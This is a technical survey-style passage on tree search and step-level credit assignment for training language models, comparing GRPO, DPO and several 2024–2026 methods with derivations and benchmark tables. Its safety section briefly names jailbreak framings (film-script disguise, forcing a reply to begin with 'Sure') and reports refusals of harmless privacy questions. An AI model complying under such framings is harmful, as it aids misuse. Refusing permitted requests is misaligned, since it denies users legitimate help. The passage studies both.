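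These pushes are also proportional to those from DPO on every leaf pair, which gave +2 to step A, +3 to A1's ending and −1 to A2's. GRPO's totals are a quarter of these: +0.5, +0.75 and −0.25. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group, then

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, g_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

On the right-hand side, pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. If rewards are 0 or 1, every other pair contributes the preferred response's gradient minus the rejected one's, as in DPO. The methods diverge as training continues because DPO reweights its pairs as their margins grow, while GRPO samples new responses from the updated model.

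### How uneven lengths distort the average

Many versions of GRPO divide each response's contribution by its length. Suppose A1 has 200 tokens and A2 has 50. Each token of step A gets 0.75/200 from A1 and −0.25/50 from A2, for a total of −0.00125. Step A becomes less likely even though its average advantage is positive. SimPO distorts DPO's treatment of shared tokens in much the same way.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PORTool*, prove that this can happen to a step that every correct response needs. Let $p$ be the probability that a response contains the step and $q$ the success rate of the responses that do. Let $L_c$, $L_w$ and $L_0$ be the average of 1/length over correct responses with the step, wrong responses with it, and responses without it. A small GRPO update makes the step less likely if

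$$(1 - pq)\,L_c < p\,\big[(1 - q)\,L_w - L_0\big]$$

For example, suppose the model takes the step 90% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those cases. The condition holds if its failures after the step are a third as long as all its other responses.

Wu and colleagues blame the practice of giving every step in a response the same advantage, but the theorem also depends on the division by length. If all responses have the same length, the theorem's condition simplifies to 1 < 0, which is never true. Without that division, a necessary step can't have a below-average success rate, so its average advantage can't be negative.

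### Comparing responses only within a tree

Comparing A1 and A2 only with each other gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel on step A, as they would in DPO. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines this comparison with the ordinary one across all responses. The researchers trained agents that answer questions by searching for information over several turns. Each node in their trees contains a thought, a search and the search results.

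For each question, Tree-GRPO starts several trees, each with one independent attempt. It then picks random steps in every tree and has the model continue from them. Continuing from a random step takes about half as much generation as a full attempt, so two trees with two extra branches each provide six responses for about as much generation as four full attempts.

Each response gets the sum of two advantages, one relative to its own tree and one relative to all the trees. If we treat the A and B responses as two trees and don't divide by the standard deviation, A1 gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and A2 gets −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. B1 and B2 each get −0.25. The average for step A is still +0.25, but the gap between its two endings has doubled from 1 to 2.

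### The link with step-level DPO

Ji and colleagues prove that the within-tree advantage and step-level DPO have gradients of the same form. They assume that a prefix $u$ has only two possible continuations, $v_w$ with reward 1 and $v_l$ with reward 0. The model writes $v_w$ with probability $p$ and $v_l$ with probability $1-p$.

For DPO, they leave out the reference model and set $\beta$ to 1. The margin is then $\log p - \log(1-p)$, and DPO's usual weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, equals $1-p$. The update follows

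$$(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, u) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_l \mid x, u)\big]$$

For the within-tree comparison, they use the expected reward, $p$, as the baseline and don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are $1-p$ for $v_w$ and $-p$ for $v_l$. Since the model samples $v_w$ with probability $p$ and $v_l$ with probability $1-p$, the expected update is

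$$p(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, u) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v_l \mid x, u)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning and DPO have the same bracket and differ only in the weight in front of it. The difference is large when success is rare. At $p = 0.1$, the weight is 0.9 for DPO and 0.09 for reinforcement learning, while at $p = 0.9$ the weights are 0.1 and 0.09. Reinforcement learning has an extra factor of $p$ because it has to sample a success before it can learn from one, whereas a DPO pair already contains one.

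These weights depend on the two simplifications. Ordinary DPO has a reference model, so every pair has the same weight at the start of training, whatever $p$ is. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as Tree-GRPO does, changes the reinforcement learning weight to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 at both $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$.

The proof relies mostly on the assumption that there are only two continuations. Making one more likely then makes the other less likely, so any method that favours $v_w$ moves the model in the same direction. Real models can continue a prefix in many correct and incorrect ways, but the identity for pairs gives a similar result without this assumption because it holds for any set of sampled responses. It implies that the within-tree update is a sum of DPO-like comparisons, provided the rewards are binary and the method doesn't weight responses by length.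 Tree-GRPO does divide by length, so in practice its update still raises or lowers the probability of the shared prefix to some extent.

### Results for search agents

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged over four test sets. The budget is the amount of generation and search allowed per question, measured in full attempts.

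| Budget | Independent responses | Trees with two extra branches each | Best tree shape tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 37.3 |

Trees score highest at every budget, and trees with four attempts score higher than independent responses with 16. Differences of a point or so are probably noise, since doubling the budget from 4 to 8 lowered the scores in both of the first two columns. One test set, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions but counts for a quarter of the average.

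Part of the gain comes from having more responses. At a budget of 4, using trees but comparing all responses in one group raised the average from 31.8 to 33.8, and adding the within-tree comparison raised it to 36.8. At a budget of 8, the corresponding scores were 31.4, 33.4 and 36.4. In both cases, the within-tree comparison accounts for about three points of the five-point gain.

The within-tree comparison alone scored 34.6 at a budget of 8, with seven responses per tree, but training collapsed at a budget of 4, with three per tree. Ji and colleagues attribute this to three responses giving too noisy a baseline. However, their run at a budget of 2 also had only a three-response baseline, because it used a single tree, which makes the within-tree and across-tree groups the same. That run still reached 31.6, so small groups may make collapse more likely but can't fully explain it.

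Trees also scored higher with four other models, with gains ranging from 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On questions that require only one fact, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.9 points. Most of these questions need only one search, so their trees have little depth.

### Masking the shared prefix

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model writes four responses to each problem from the start. The method also cuts off a failed response partway and samples four new endings. These endings form their own group, with their own mean and standard deviation, and the update for this group excludes the shared prefix.

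The advantages in such a group add up to zero, so their effects on the shared prefix would cancel even without a mask if every response had equal weight. But the loss divides by length, which gives responses unequal weight, and the mask removes the net effect this would have on the prefix. The method also divides by the length of the new ending instead of the full response, so a long prefix doesn't weaken the training signal.

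Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) cuts the failed response at a random step. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the same model to find its first mistake and cuts just before it, much as Step-DPO does with an outside judge. In theory, if only a fraction $p$ of the states a model visits have a substantially better next step, an oracle that picks those states as cut points reduces the number of samples required by a factor of $p^2$. This result is for an idealised algorithm, and the model finds its own errors much less reliably than an oracle would.

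Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, using about eight responses per problem for every method. SRPO had the best result on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on six with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. RRPO performed about as well as GRPO. Some of the Qwen results are below, given as means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
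|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

None of these methods made the model better at olympiad problems, the kind it trained on, but its physics score rose by almost 19 points with SRPO. Samanta and colleagues interpret such gains as generalisation, but some of the improvement could also come from a change in how the model presents its answers. The physics results also vary widely between runs.

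The coding experiment is clearer. OLMo trained on 383 programming problems, with some of each problem's tests held back for evaluation. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO and RRPO, and ended with a higher pass rate than either. RRPO also masks the prefix, so branching and masking alone don't explain SRPO's advantage, and the location of the branch point seems to matter more.

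### Global and local advantages

*TreeRL* takes the opposite approach and gives each shared step an explicit score. For a step $s$, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, estimate the prefix value $V(s)$ from the leaves below it. The step's training signal is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|L(s)|}}\Big[\underbrace{V(s) - V(\text{root})}_{\text{global}} + \underbrace{V(s) - V(\text{parent})}_{\text{local}}\Big]$$

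where $|L(s)|$ is the number of leaves below the step. The global advantage compares the step with the average response, and the local one measures how much it improved on the text before it. For A1's ending, these are 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25. A2's ending gets −0.25 − 0.5 = −0.75. Tree-GRPO gives the endings the same totals before scaling.

Step A has a global advantage of 0.25 and the same local advantage, because its parent is the root. Dividing their sum by $\sqrt 2$ gives 0.35. Because A appears in two training sequences, its total push is 0.71. Hou and colleagues introduced the square root to prevent overfitting to steps that appear in many sequences, and report that it improved performance.

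With this correction, a step's total push grows with the square root of its number of leaves. This is a reasonable compromise between counting every leaf in full and ignoring the number of leaves, because the precision of an average grows at the same rate.

The trees branch at the tokens the model was least certain about. With the main settings, each prompt has six trees and 30 responses, and generating them takes about as many tokens as 16 independent responses. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

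| Model | Before | Independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

TreeRL gained 1.3 to 2.9 points over training on independent responses. As with Tree-GRPO, some of this gain may come from the larger number of responses, since each update used 480 instead of 256. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that TreeRL therefore used more computation for training, although both methods used a similar amount for generation.

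Branching at uncertain tokens may also bias the values. Suppose the model wrote a token that had a probability of only 5%, and the search adds two new continuations from just before it. The original continuation then makes up a third of the prefix's average, even though the model would rarely write it.

### Using the best descendant or the average

Averaging can hide one good continuation among several bad ones. Wu and colleagues address this in PORTool, which trains agents to use tools such as weather and flight searches. A judge gives each finished response +1 if it is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the agent couldn't complete the task. PORTool bases each step's score on either the best or the average result among its descendants.

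The rule scores each sibling by the result of its best descendant. If these best results are equal, it uses averages instead. The worked example compares two tool calls, here called S and T, with four completions each.

| Step | Results of its completions | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | +1, −1, −1, −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| T | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +1 | +0.5 |

Steps S and T can both lead to a correct answer, so their best results are the same. The rule therefore compares their averages and favours T, which succeeds more often. If all four completions of S had failed, the best results would have been −1 for S and +1 for T, and the rule would have compared those instead.

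Exact ties may be uncommon in practice, because PORTool multiplies a result by 0.95 for each step between the current one and the end, and adds a small reward for well-formed tool calls. Suppose S's only success comes two steps later, and each of T's three successes comes three steps later. Their best scores are then 0.90 and 0.86, so the rule favours S without comparing averages, although S fails three times out of four.

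Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this small gap. With only two siblings, the higher score becomes +1 and the lower becomes −1, whether the original gap was 0.04 or 2. PORTool adds a second term, the average GRPO advantage over all responses that contain the step. This term favours T, but it may not outweigh the first.

The second term also fixes the length problem. Each copy of a shared step gets the same average advantage, so dividing by different lengths can change the size of the step's total update but not its direction.

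Wu and colleagues tested PORTool on 535 real queries to a virtual assistant. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 46.1% for GRPO, 48.2% for the best of the other methods and 52.0% for PORTool. With Qwen3-1.7B, PORTool scored 46.6%, compared with 42.8% for the best alternative, a version of GRPO that also rewards correct formatting. PORTool used slightly fewer tool calls than any other method with both models. In a separate check, a GPT-4o judge's ratings matched human labels 94% of the time, but training and evaluation both relied on an AI judge, so the models may have learned some of its preferences.

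Among the scoring rules, the switching rule performed best, followed by always using the best descendant and then always using the average. Combining the comparison between siblings with the average over whole responses worked better than using either alone, and the sibling comparison alone worked much better than the whole-response average alone.

### Comparing each step only with its siblings

Lyu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, train models that reason about images. Their trees branch every 100 tokens or when the model writes a marker to show that it is looking at the image again. The value of a step is the average value of its children, and its advantage is

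$$A_{\text{sib}}(s) = \frac{V(s) - \text{mean of siblings' values}}{\text{standard deviation of siblings' values}}$$

with the step itself included among the siblings. Steps A and B have values of 0.5 and 0, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. The endings of A1 and A2 also get +1 and −1, and those of B1 and B2 get 0 because they tie. Each step is a separate training example, so the update counts step A once, however many responses contain it.

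Averaging over children differs from TreeRL's average over leaves when some branches have more completions than others. If the search completed B eight times and every attempt failed, the root's value would be 0.1 as an average over the ten leaves but still 0.25 as an average over A and B. If A and B were sampled independently from the model, the average over children is closer to the model's own success rate, because the number of times the search completes a branch doesn't affect how often the model would choose it.

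The method scored higher than GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, on both main test sets, Geometry3K (geometry problems with diagrams) and K12 (school-level problems with images).

| Model and test set | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO | Multi-Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Geometry3K | 42.6 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Geometry3K | 51.3 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, K12 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
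| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, K12 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 67.7 |

The method has a clear lead on Geometry3K, but with the larger model on K12, its lead over DAPO is almost zero. With equal total computation on Geometry3K, it beat GRPO at all 11 checkpoints, by 2.0 to 8.7 points, so the gain isn't just a result of more sampling.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from comparing siblings, because the method also keeps recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on them again, which GRPO doesn't do. Lyu and colleagues cite the larger share of steps with non-zero advantages as another benefit. But dividing by the siblings' standard deviation gives two steps with values of 0.52 and 0.48 the same advantages as two with values of 0.9 and 0.1, so a non-zero advantage can reflect sampling noise as easily as a real difference.

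### When to mask and when to average

The next table compares the total push on each part of the rectangle tree. It leaves out division by length and by the standard deviation, and it treats A and B as separate trees when the method uses several trees.

| Method | Step A | Step B | A1's ending | A2's ending | Each ending under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all four responses | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
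| Within-tree comparison or masked prefix | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Ji and colleagues, both comparisons | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Hou and colleagues | +0.71 | −0.71 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Lyu and colleagues | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

All these methods favour A1's ending over A2's. They disagree about step A, which gets anything from no push to +0.71.

Averaging adds noise when a step makes little difference. If the step doesn't change the chance of success, its correct credit is zero, which is what a mask gives it. An average over a few completions will usually be above or below the baseline by chance. With $n$ completions and a baseline that we know accurately, the average is closer to the true credit than zero is, in mean squared error, only if

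$$|V(u) - V(\text{root})| > \sqrt{\frac{V(u)\,(1 - V(u))}{n}}$$

For a prefix that succeeds about half the time, the threshold is 0.25 with four completions and about 0.13 with 16. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that only a few reasoning steps matter much, so most steps probably change the chance of success by less than the threshold. An average therefore adds more noise than information for a typical step in a small tree.

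But the noise in an average tends to cancel over many batches, whereas a mask leaves out the same information every time. If every update masked the opening steps, the model would never learn which opening to choose. This may be partly why Samanta and colleagues got better results on most benchmarks by keeping four ordinary responses than by taking all eight from one masked prefix.

Masking the prefix loses the most information when the prefix already contains the mistake. In the coding experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the prefixes SRPO chose did. At least one of the four new endings succeeded for 16.3% of these faulty prefixes, compared with 28.7% of the sound ones. That gap is evidence against the faulty prefixes, but the masked update can't use it. If all four endings fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though four failures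 are a reason to avoid the prefix.

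## Does the approach work where no answer can be checked?

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics, where a program can compare each final answer with the known one. Essays, refusals and negotiations have no known answer, so the rewards at the leaves have to come from a person, a language model acting as judge, a trained reward model or a measure of whether a task succeeded. Qiu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to judge conversations and summaries. Once the leaves have rewards, backup and DPO work as before, but errors in the rewards pass into every pair.

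### Why an unfinished response is harder to judge

A judge that sees only the first section of an essay has to predict how the model will continue, because the value of a prefix is an average over the model's own continuations. If the section leaves out a topic the user asked for, the model may or may not cover it later. A judge that writes better than the model may approve of an ambitious opening that the model can't finish.

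A developer can have the model complete the response several times and average the judge's ratings of the finished versions, so the judge doesn't have to predict how the response will turn out. More completions make the average more precise. Rating the unfinished text directly takes less compute, but if the judge overestimates how well the model will finish by half a point, repeating the rating won't remove the error. When two unfinished responses that share a prefix are compared, the error cancels if it affects both ratings equally.

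The table shows how methods for four kinds of task get their labels. All four train with DPO.

| Task | Where the tree branches | Source of the labels | Text that the loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | At each reasoning step | The model in training rates finished answers | One step |
| Long-form writing | Between sections of up to 2,048 tokens | A larger model rates unfinished drafts | One section |
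| Dialogue with social goals | At the turn where a conversation went wrong | GPT-4o picks the turn and rates finished conversations | Usually three turns |
| Tool use | At each tool call | Whether the attempt ended with an answer | One call |

### Safety training

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests with an immediate apology are often easy to trick. An attacker can present the request as part of a film script, or ask for a reply that opens with "Sure", and the model may comply. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about the risks before answering. It first fine-tunes a model on just under 20,000 responses that GPT-4o wrote as a series of reasoning steps followed by a final answer. The model then builds search trees over its own reasoning, with four candidates for each step.

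The model rates each final answer for helpfulness, $H$, and safety, $S$. Both scores lie between −1 and 1, and $S$ is positive only for safe answers. The reward is

$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S\,(H + 2)$$

Since $H + 2$ is always positive, every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one, because detailed help with a crime is worse than vague help.

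Suppose a refusal has $S = 1$ and $H = -1$, for a reward of 1, and full compliance with a harmful request has $S = -1$ and $H = 1$, for a reward of −3. If all four completions of one step refuse, its value is 1. If two completions of its sibling refuse and two comply fully, the sibling's value is −1. The first step is preferred, although nobody has rated the reasoning in either step. A pair enters the training data only if the preferred step's value is high enough and exceeds the other's by a large enough margin. The loss is step-level DPO with a small supervised term that preserves the format.

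The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. StrongReject scores range from 0 to 1 and measure resistance to two methods of disguising harmful requests. The WildChat column shows the percentage of toxic prompts refused. AlpacaEval measures helpfulness as a win rate against GPT-4, and AdvGLUE measures accuracy on text altered to mislead a model.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | AlpacaEval | AdvGLUE |
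|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.41 | 47.9 | 25.6 | 58.3 |
| Whole-response DPO, without reasoning | 0.51 | 54.8 | 15.3 | 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 0.65 | 50.7 | 31.2 | 70.6 |
| The same, then three rounds of search and DPO | 0.88 | 69.9 | 38.7 | 69.2 |

About half of the gain on StrongReject and all of the gain in robustness on AdvGLUE came from the fine-tuning. With Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, however, the search rounds improved robustness from 70.6% to 74.1%.

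The second row isn't a fair test of whole-response training, because that model never learned to reason before answering. A separate, much fairer experiment used equal numbers of step-level and whole-response pairs from the same trees, with one round of training on each. Step-level training scored 0.70 on StrongReject, compared with 0.67 for whole-response training. The scores were 34.5% and 32.9% on AlpacaEval, and 86.8% and 86.5% on GSM8K. Both sets of pairs required the same amount of search, and the whole-response pairs contained at least as much text, so the small advantage of step-level training probably comes from the finer comparison. Building new trees after each round had a larger effect. With all the prompts in a single round, the StrongReject score was 0.73 instead of 0.88.

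Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on pairs of partial solutions from the same depth of a tree, whether or not they shared a parent. Unlike sibling pairs, these pairs can show which line of reasoning is better. Using this reward model to guide the search for an answer raised the StrongReject score to 0.94.

The refusal tests contain only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. The AlpacaEval result rules out refusal on that scale. But on InfoFlow, a test of judgement about privacy, Llama's score fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third, and Qwen's fell from 0.86 after the second to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues attribute a rival method's much larger fall partly to refusals of harmless questions, and a milder version of this may have happened here.

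Self-rating is another risk, because a model that misses a disguised harmful request when answering may also miss it when rating the answer. Backup would then reward the reasoning that led to the harmful answer. The StrongReject scores come from GPT-4o, however, so any overly high self-ratings can't have inflated them.

### Long-form writing

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write texts of several thousand words. Its trees have up to four levels, with four candidate sections at each branch point. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads the text so far and rates each new section from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy, usefulness and reading experience. The preferred section is the one with the highest average rating, provided it doesn't contradict facts stored from earlier sections. The rejected section is a random sibling.

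The rating instructions suit finished texts better than drafts because they tell the judge to score incomplete content lower, and the first section of a long report is always incomplete. This lowers every sibling's score, but it might still favor a section that hurries through every requested topic over one that develops the first topic properly.

Many of the preferred sections have low ratings, so Ping and colleagues improve the weakest ones. If a preferred section averages 2.5 or less, the judge compares it with a sibling that scored higher on one of the principles and suggests changes. The model rewrites the section using up to three suggestions, and the new version becomes the preferred one. The training prompt leaves out the suggestions, so the model must learn to write the improved version without them.

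The whole-response baseline used the same 2,500 prompts. The model wrote four full responses to each and was trained to prefer the best one over a random one of the others. Both methods also trained the model on a general preference dataset. Each table cell gives a score for matching the requested length and then GPT-4o's quality score, averaged over four length ranges.

| Training | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 7B |
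|---|---|---|
| Before | 83.1 / 85.1 | 79.5 / 85.1 |
| Whole-response DPO | 84.7 / 85.7 | 81.3 / 85.1 |
| Step-level pairs, no rewriting | 85.5 / 86.3 | 81.8 / 85.1 |
| Step-level pairs with rewriting | 87.4 / 88.3 | 83.5 / 88.5 |

(The paper gives 85.6 as the average length score for whole-response DPO on Llama, but its scores for the four ranges average 84.7.)

Without rewriting, step-level pairs beat whole-response DPO by less than one point on every measure. GPT-4o's quality scores for the same model vary by about half a point between runs, so some of these differences may be noise. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting, which makes the preferred text better. There is no comparison with whole-response DPO trained on preferred responses rewritten in the same way. The tree also provides up to four pairs per prompt, compared with one for the baseline.

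The full method helped most with texts of over 4,000 words, where it raised Qwen's length score from 58.7 to 71.1, while whole-response DPO raised it to 60.9. On LongGenBench, which tests whether a long text includes all its assigned parts, whole-response DPO accounted for most of the gain. Llama's completion rate at the shorter of two lengths was 46.0% before training, 65.0% with whole-response DPO and 69.4% with the full method.

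Three students also compared finished texts from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained models in 62% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the untrained ones in 22% to 32%. The students agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They didn't compare the method with whole-response DPO.

### Dialogue with social goals

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trains agents in SOTOPIA, a simulation where two characters with private goals negotiate, compete or cooperate. GPT-4o rates each finished conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the agent achieved its goal and from −5 to 5 for its effect on the relationship.

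If an agent scores below 7 for its goal, GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered and could have been better. The conversation is restarted from that turn five times. If the best result scores higher than the failed conversation, the two form a pair. The procedure resembles Step-DPO, but what counts as a mistake in a conversation is partly a matter of opinion. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs, and on average they considered GPT-4o's choice of turn correct in 27, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in two. In the ambiguous cases, they usually found the choice reasonable but couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

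A new ending may go better than the old one only because the other character was more agreeable. If the old ending and five new ones all came from the same distribution, the best new one would beat the old one five times in six, ignoring ties. The old conversation was also chosen for its low score, which makes it even easier to beat. Ma and colleagues point out that restarting partway through leaves the other character less room to behave differently, but this doesn't remove the effect of picking the best of five.

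The method doesn't credit everything after the branch point. GPT-4o selects the part of the better conversation that explains its higher score, and the loss compares this segment with one of equal length from the failed conversation. If the segments start at turn $e$ and end at turn $e+k$, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m_e + m_{e+1} + \dots + m_{e+k}\big)$$

Here $m_t$ is the DPO margin between what the agent said at turn $t$ of the better conversation and what it said at turn $t$ of the failed one, each given the conversation before it. The partner's words are part of that context, but the loss doesn't train the agent to produce them.

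Ma and colleagues require both segments to have the same number of turns because their derivation adds the same unknown constant to the reward of every turn, and these constants cancel only if the numbers match. However, the derivation also defines the reward of each turn using the probabilities of the turns before it. The sum of the rewards should therefore include early turns more often than late ones, but the published loss counts each turn once.

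The experiments better support using short, equal segments. All the agents in the table started from Llama-3.1-8B and first learned to imitate GPT-4-turbo's conversations. Each cell gives the goal score, then the relationship score.

| Text compared in training | Talking to itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 |
| One turn after the branch point | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 |
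| Everything after the branch point | 8.19 / 3.34 | 7.97 / 3.01 |
| Whole conversations, sampled from the start | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 |
| Three turns after the branch point | 8.40 / 3.64 | 8.10 / 3.13 |
| Segment chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 |

The comparison with whole conversations is reasonably fair, since both methods used the same failed conversations and sampled five new ones for each. Training on everything after the branch point did slightly worse than training on whole conversations, so sharing a prefix didn't help by itself. Training on a single turn did even worse, perhaps because a good social move often takes several turns to work. The advantage came from leaving out the end of the conversation, from making the segments equally long, or from both.

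Training collapsed when the rejected segment had two more turns than the preferred one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the constants that fail to cancel, but a simpler explanation is that the loss lowered the probability of more text than it raised.

Training on the chosen segments beat training on whole conversations by 0.27 goal points when the agent talked to itself, but by only 0.11 when it talked to GPT-4o. In the first test, the partner had received the same training, so both sides of the conversation improved. Each result comes from a single test run. GPT-4o also chose the branch points and segments as well as scoring the tests, so the agents may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly.

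### Tool use

*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes its preference pairs from ToolBench, a dataset in which ChatGPT answers requests by calling online services such as product databases. ChatGPT followed one series of calls until it had an answer or gave up. If it gave up, it went back and tried a different call. Earlier work had trained models on ToolBench to imitate only the successful paths.

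To use the failures, Chen and colleagues follow each successful path and look for points where ChatGPT also tried another call. They treat the call on the successful path as preferred and the other as rejected. In one example, the model has already fetched a product's details and reviews. The preferred call fetches current offers on the product, and the rejected call fetches the details again.

A rejected call may have been sensible but led to failure because of a later mistake or an offline service. The labels come from one search, without averaging over several completions, so such calls remain in the data as rejected.

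The resulting model, TP-LLaMA, started from Llama-2-7B and trained on 8,202 pairs. Its average pass rate over six sets of tasks was 65%, compared with 53% after fine-tuning on successful paths alone. It also finished in fewer steps, 22.6 on average instead of 32.1. Pass rates rose by 8 to 18 points with three other starting models.

However, a task originally counted as passed if the model declared that it had an answer and the text contained no phrase such as "sorry". A stricter test also required GPT-3.5 to judge that the answer solved the request. TP-LLaMA's gain then fell from 12 points to 7 with one version of GPT-3.5 and to 3 with another. Chen and colleagues explain that their model tends to offer a partial answer where others give up, which the original measure rewards. Limits on access to the services also left fewer valid tasks in the stricter test, especially complex ones, on which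 the model usually does best.

The experiments don't show whether step-level pairs are better than whole-response pairs. Chen and colleagues describe how to build pairs from whole paths and argue that such pairs would generalise badly, but report no results for them. The fine-tuned baseline had no preference training, so the gain could come from learning from failures in any form. Later work on trees of tool calls includes PORTool (2026), which uses reinforcement learning and an AI judge of finished responses.

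### People comparing continuations

None of these four methods trains on people's choices between siblings, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did. People read a book excerpt and picked the best of four continuations, looking for either positive sentiment or vivid description. Training worked about equally well with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 of these judgements. On the sentiment task, people preferred the resulting model's text in 77% of contexts over text from a model trained with an automatic sentiment classifier. The judges could see sentiment and vividness in a short passage, so they didn't need to predict how the story would end.

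*RankGen* (2022) used human comparisons to evaluate models, not to train them. People read 200 to 250 words of text and chose between two continuations of 80 to 100 words, without knowing which model had written which. To qualify, they had to tell the real continuation from a distractor at least 80% of the time. Human accuracy on this test was estimated at 90% to 95%. Choosing between two plausible model-written continuations is presumably harder.

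People still compare replies that share a prefix, but often the prefix is a conversation and the replies are complete. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of replies, and the dataset keeps the three judgements that agree most. These comparisons avoid the problem of unfinished responses, but they don't show where in a reply a fault lies.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) asks people to highlight the parts of a response that they like and dislike. A model then rewrites the disliked parts one at a time, from left to right. Consecutive versions should therefore share the text before the edited part, as in Step-DPO. But annotators don't have to mark every fault, so they may not approve of the passages they leave unhighlighted.

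## When is branching worth its cost, and what are the alternatives?

Estimating the value of every step in a response takes much more generation than writing the response. Suppose a response has $T$ steps of equal length, and a developer samples $K$ completions after each step except the last, where the checker's reward is enough. Early completions have to write almost the whole response again, and late ones only the end. The total, measured in full responses, is

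$$K\,\frac{T-1}{2}$$

With ten steps and eight completions per step, labelling one response costs as much generation as writing 36 more.

If steps stay about the same size, doubling the length of a response doubles both the number of steps and the length of each completion, so labelling every step takes roughly four times as much generation. This is a serious problem for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of competition problems, while GPT-4o used 711. At these lengths, labelling every step would take about 150 times as many tokens for the reasoning model as for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version, trained on about 5.3 million responses. Labelling ten steps in each, with eight completions per step, would have multiplied the amount of generation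 by 37.

A tree reduces the compute needed per label because each completion counts towards the estimated value of every prefix on its path, but each estimate then depends on only a few completions.

### Storing the prefix once

Trees can save work during training. Suppose a 600-token prefix has four continuations of 200 tokens each. Four separate responses contain 3,200 tokens, but storing the prefix once leaves only 1,400. For $n$ continuations of $c$ tokens after a prefix of $p$ tokens, the number of tokens falls by a factor of

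$$\frac{n(p+c)}{p+nc}$$

which is 2.3 in this example. With more continuations the factor approaches $(p+c)/c$, or 4. For a single pair it is 1.6, and no pair can save more than a factor of 2.

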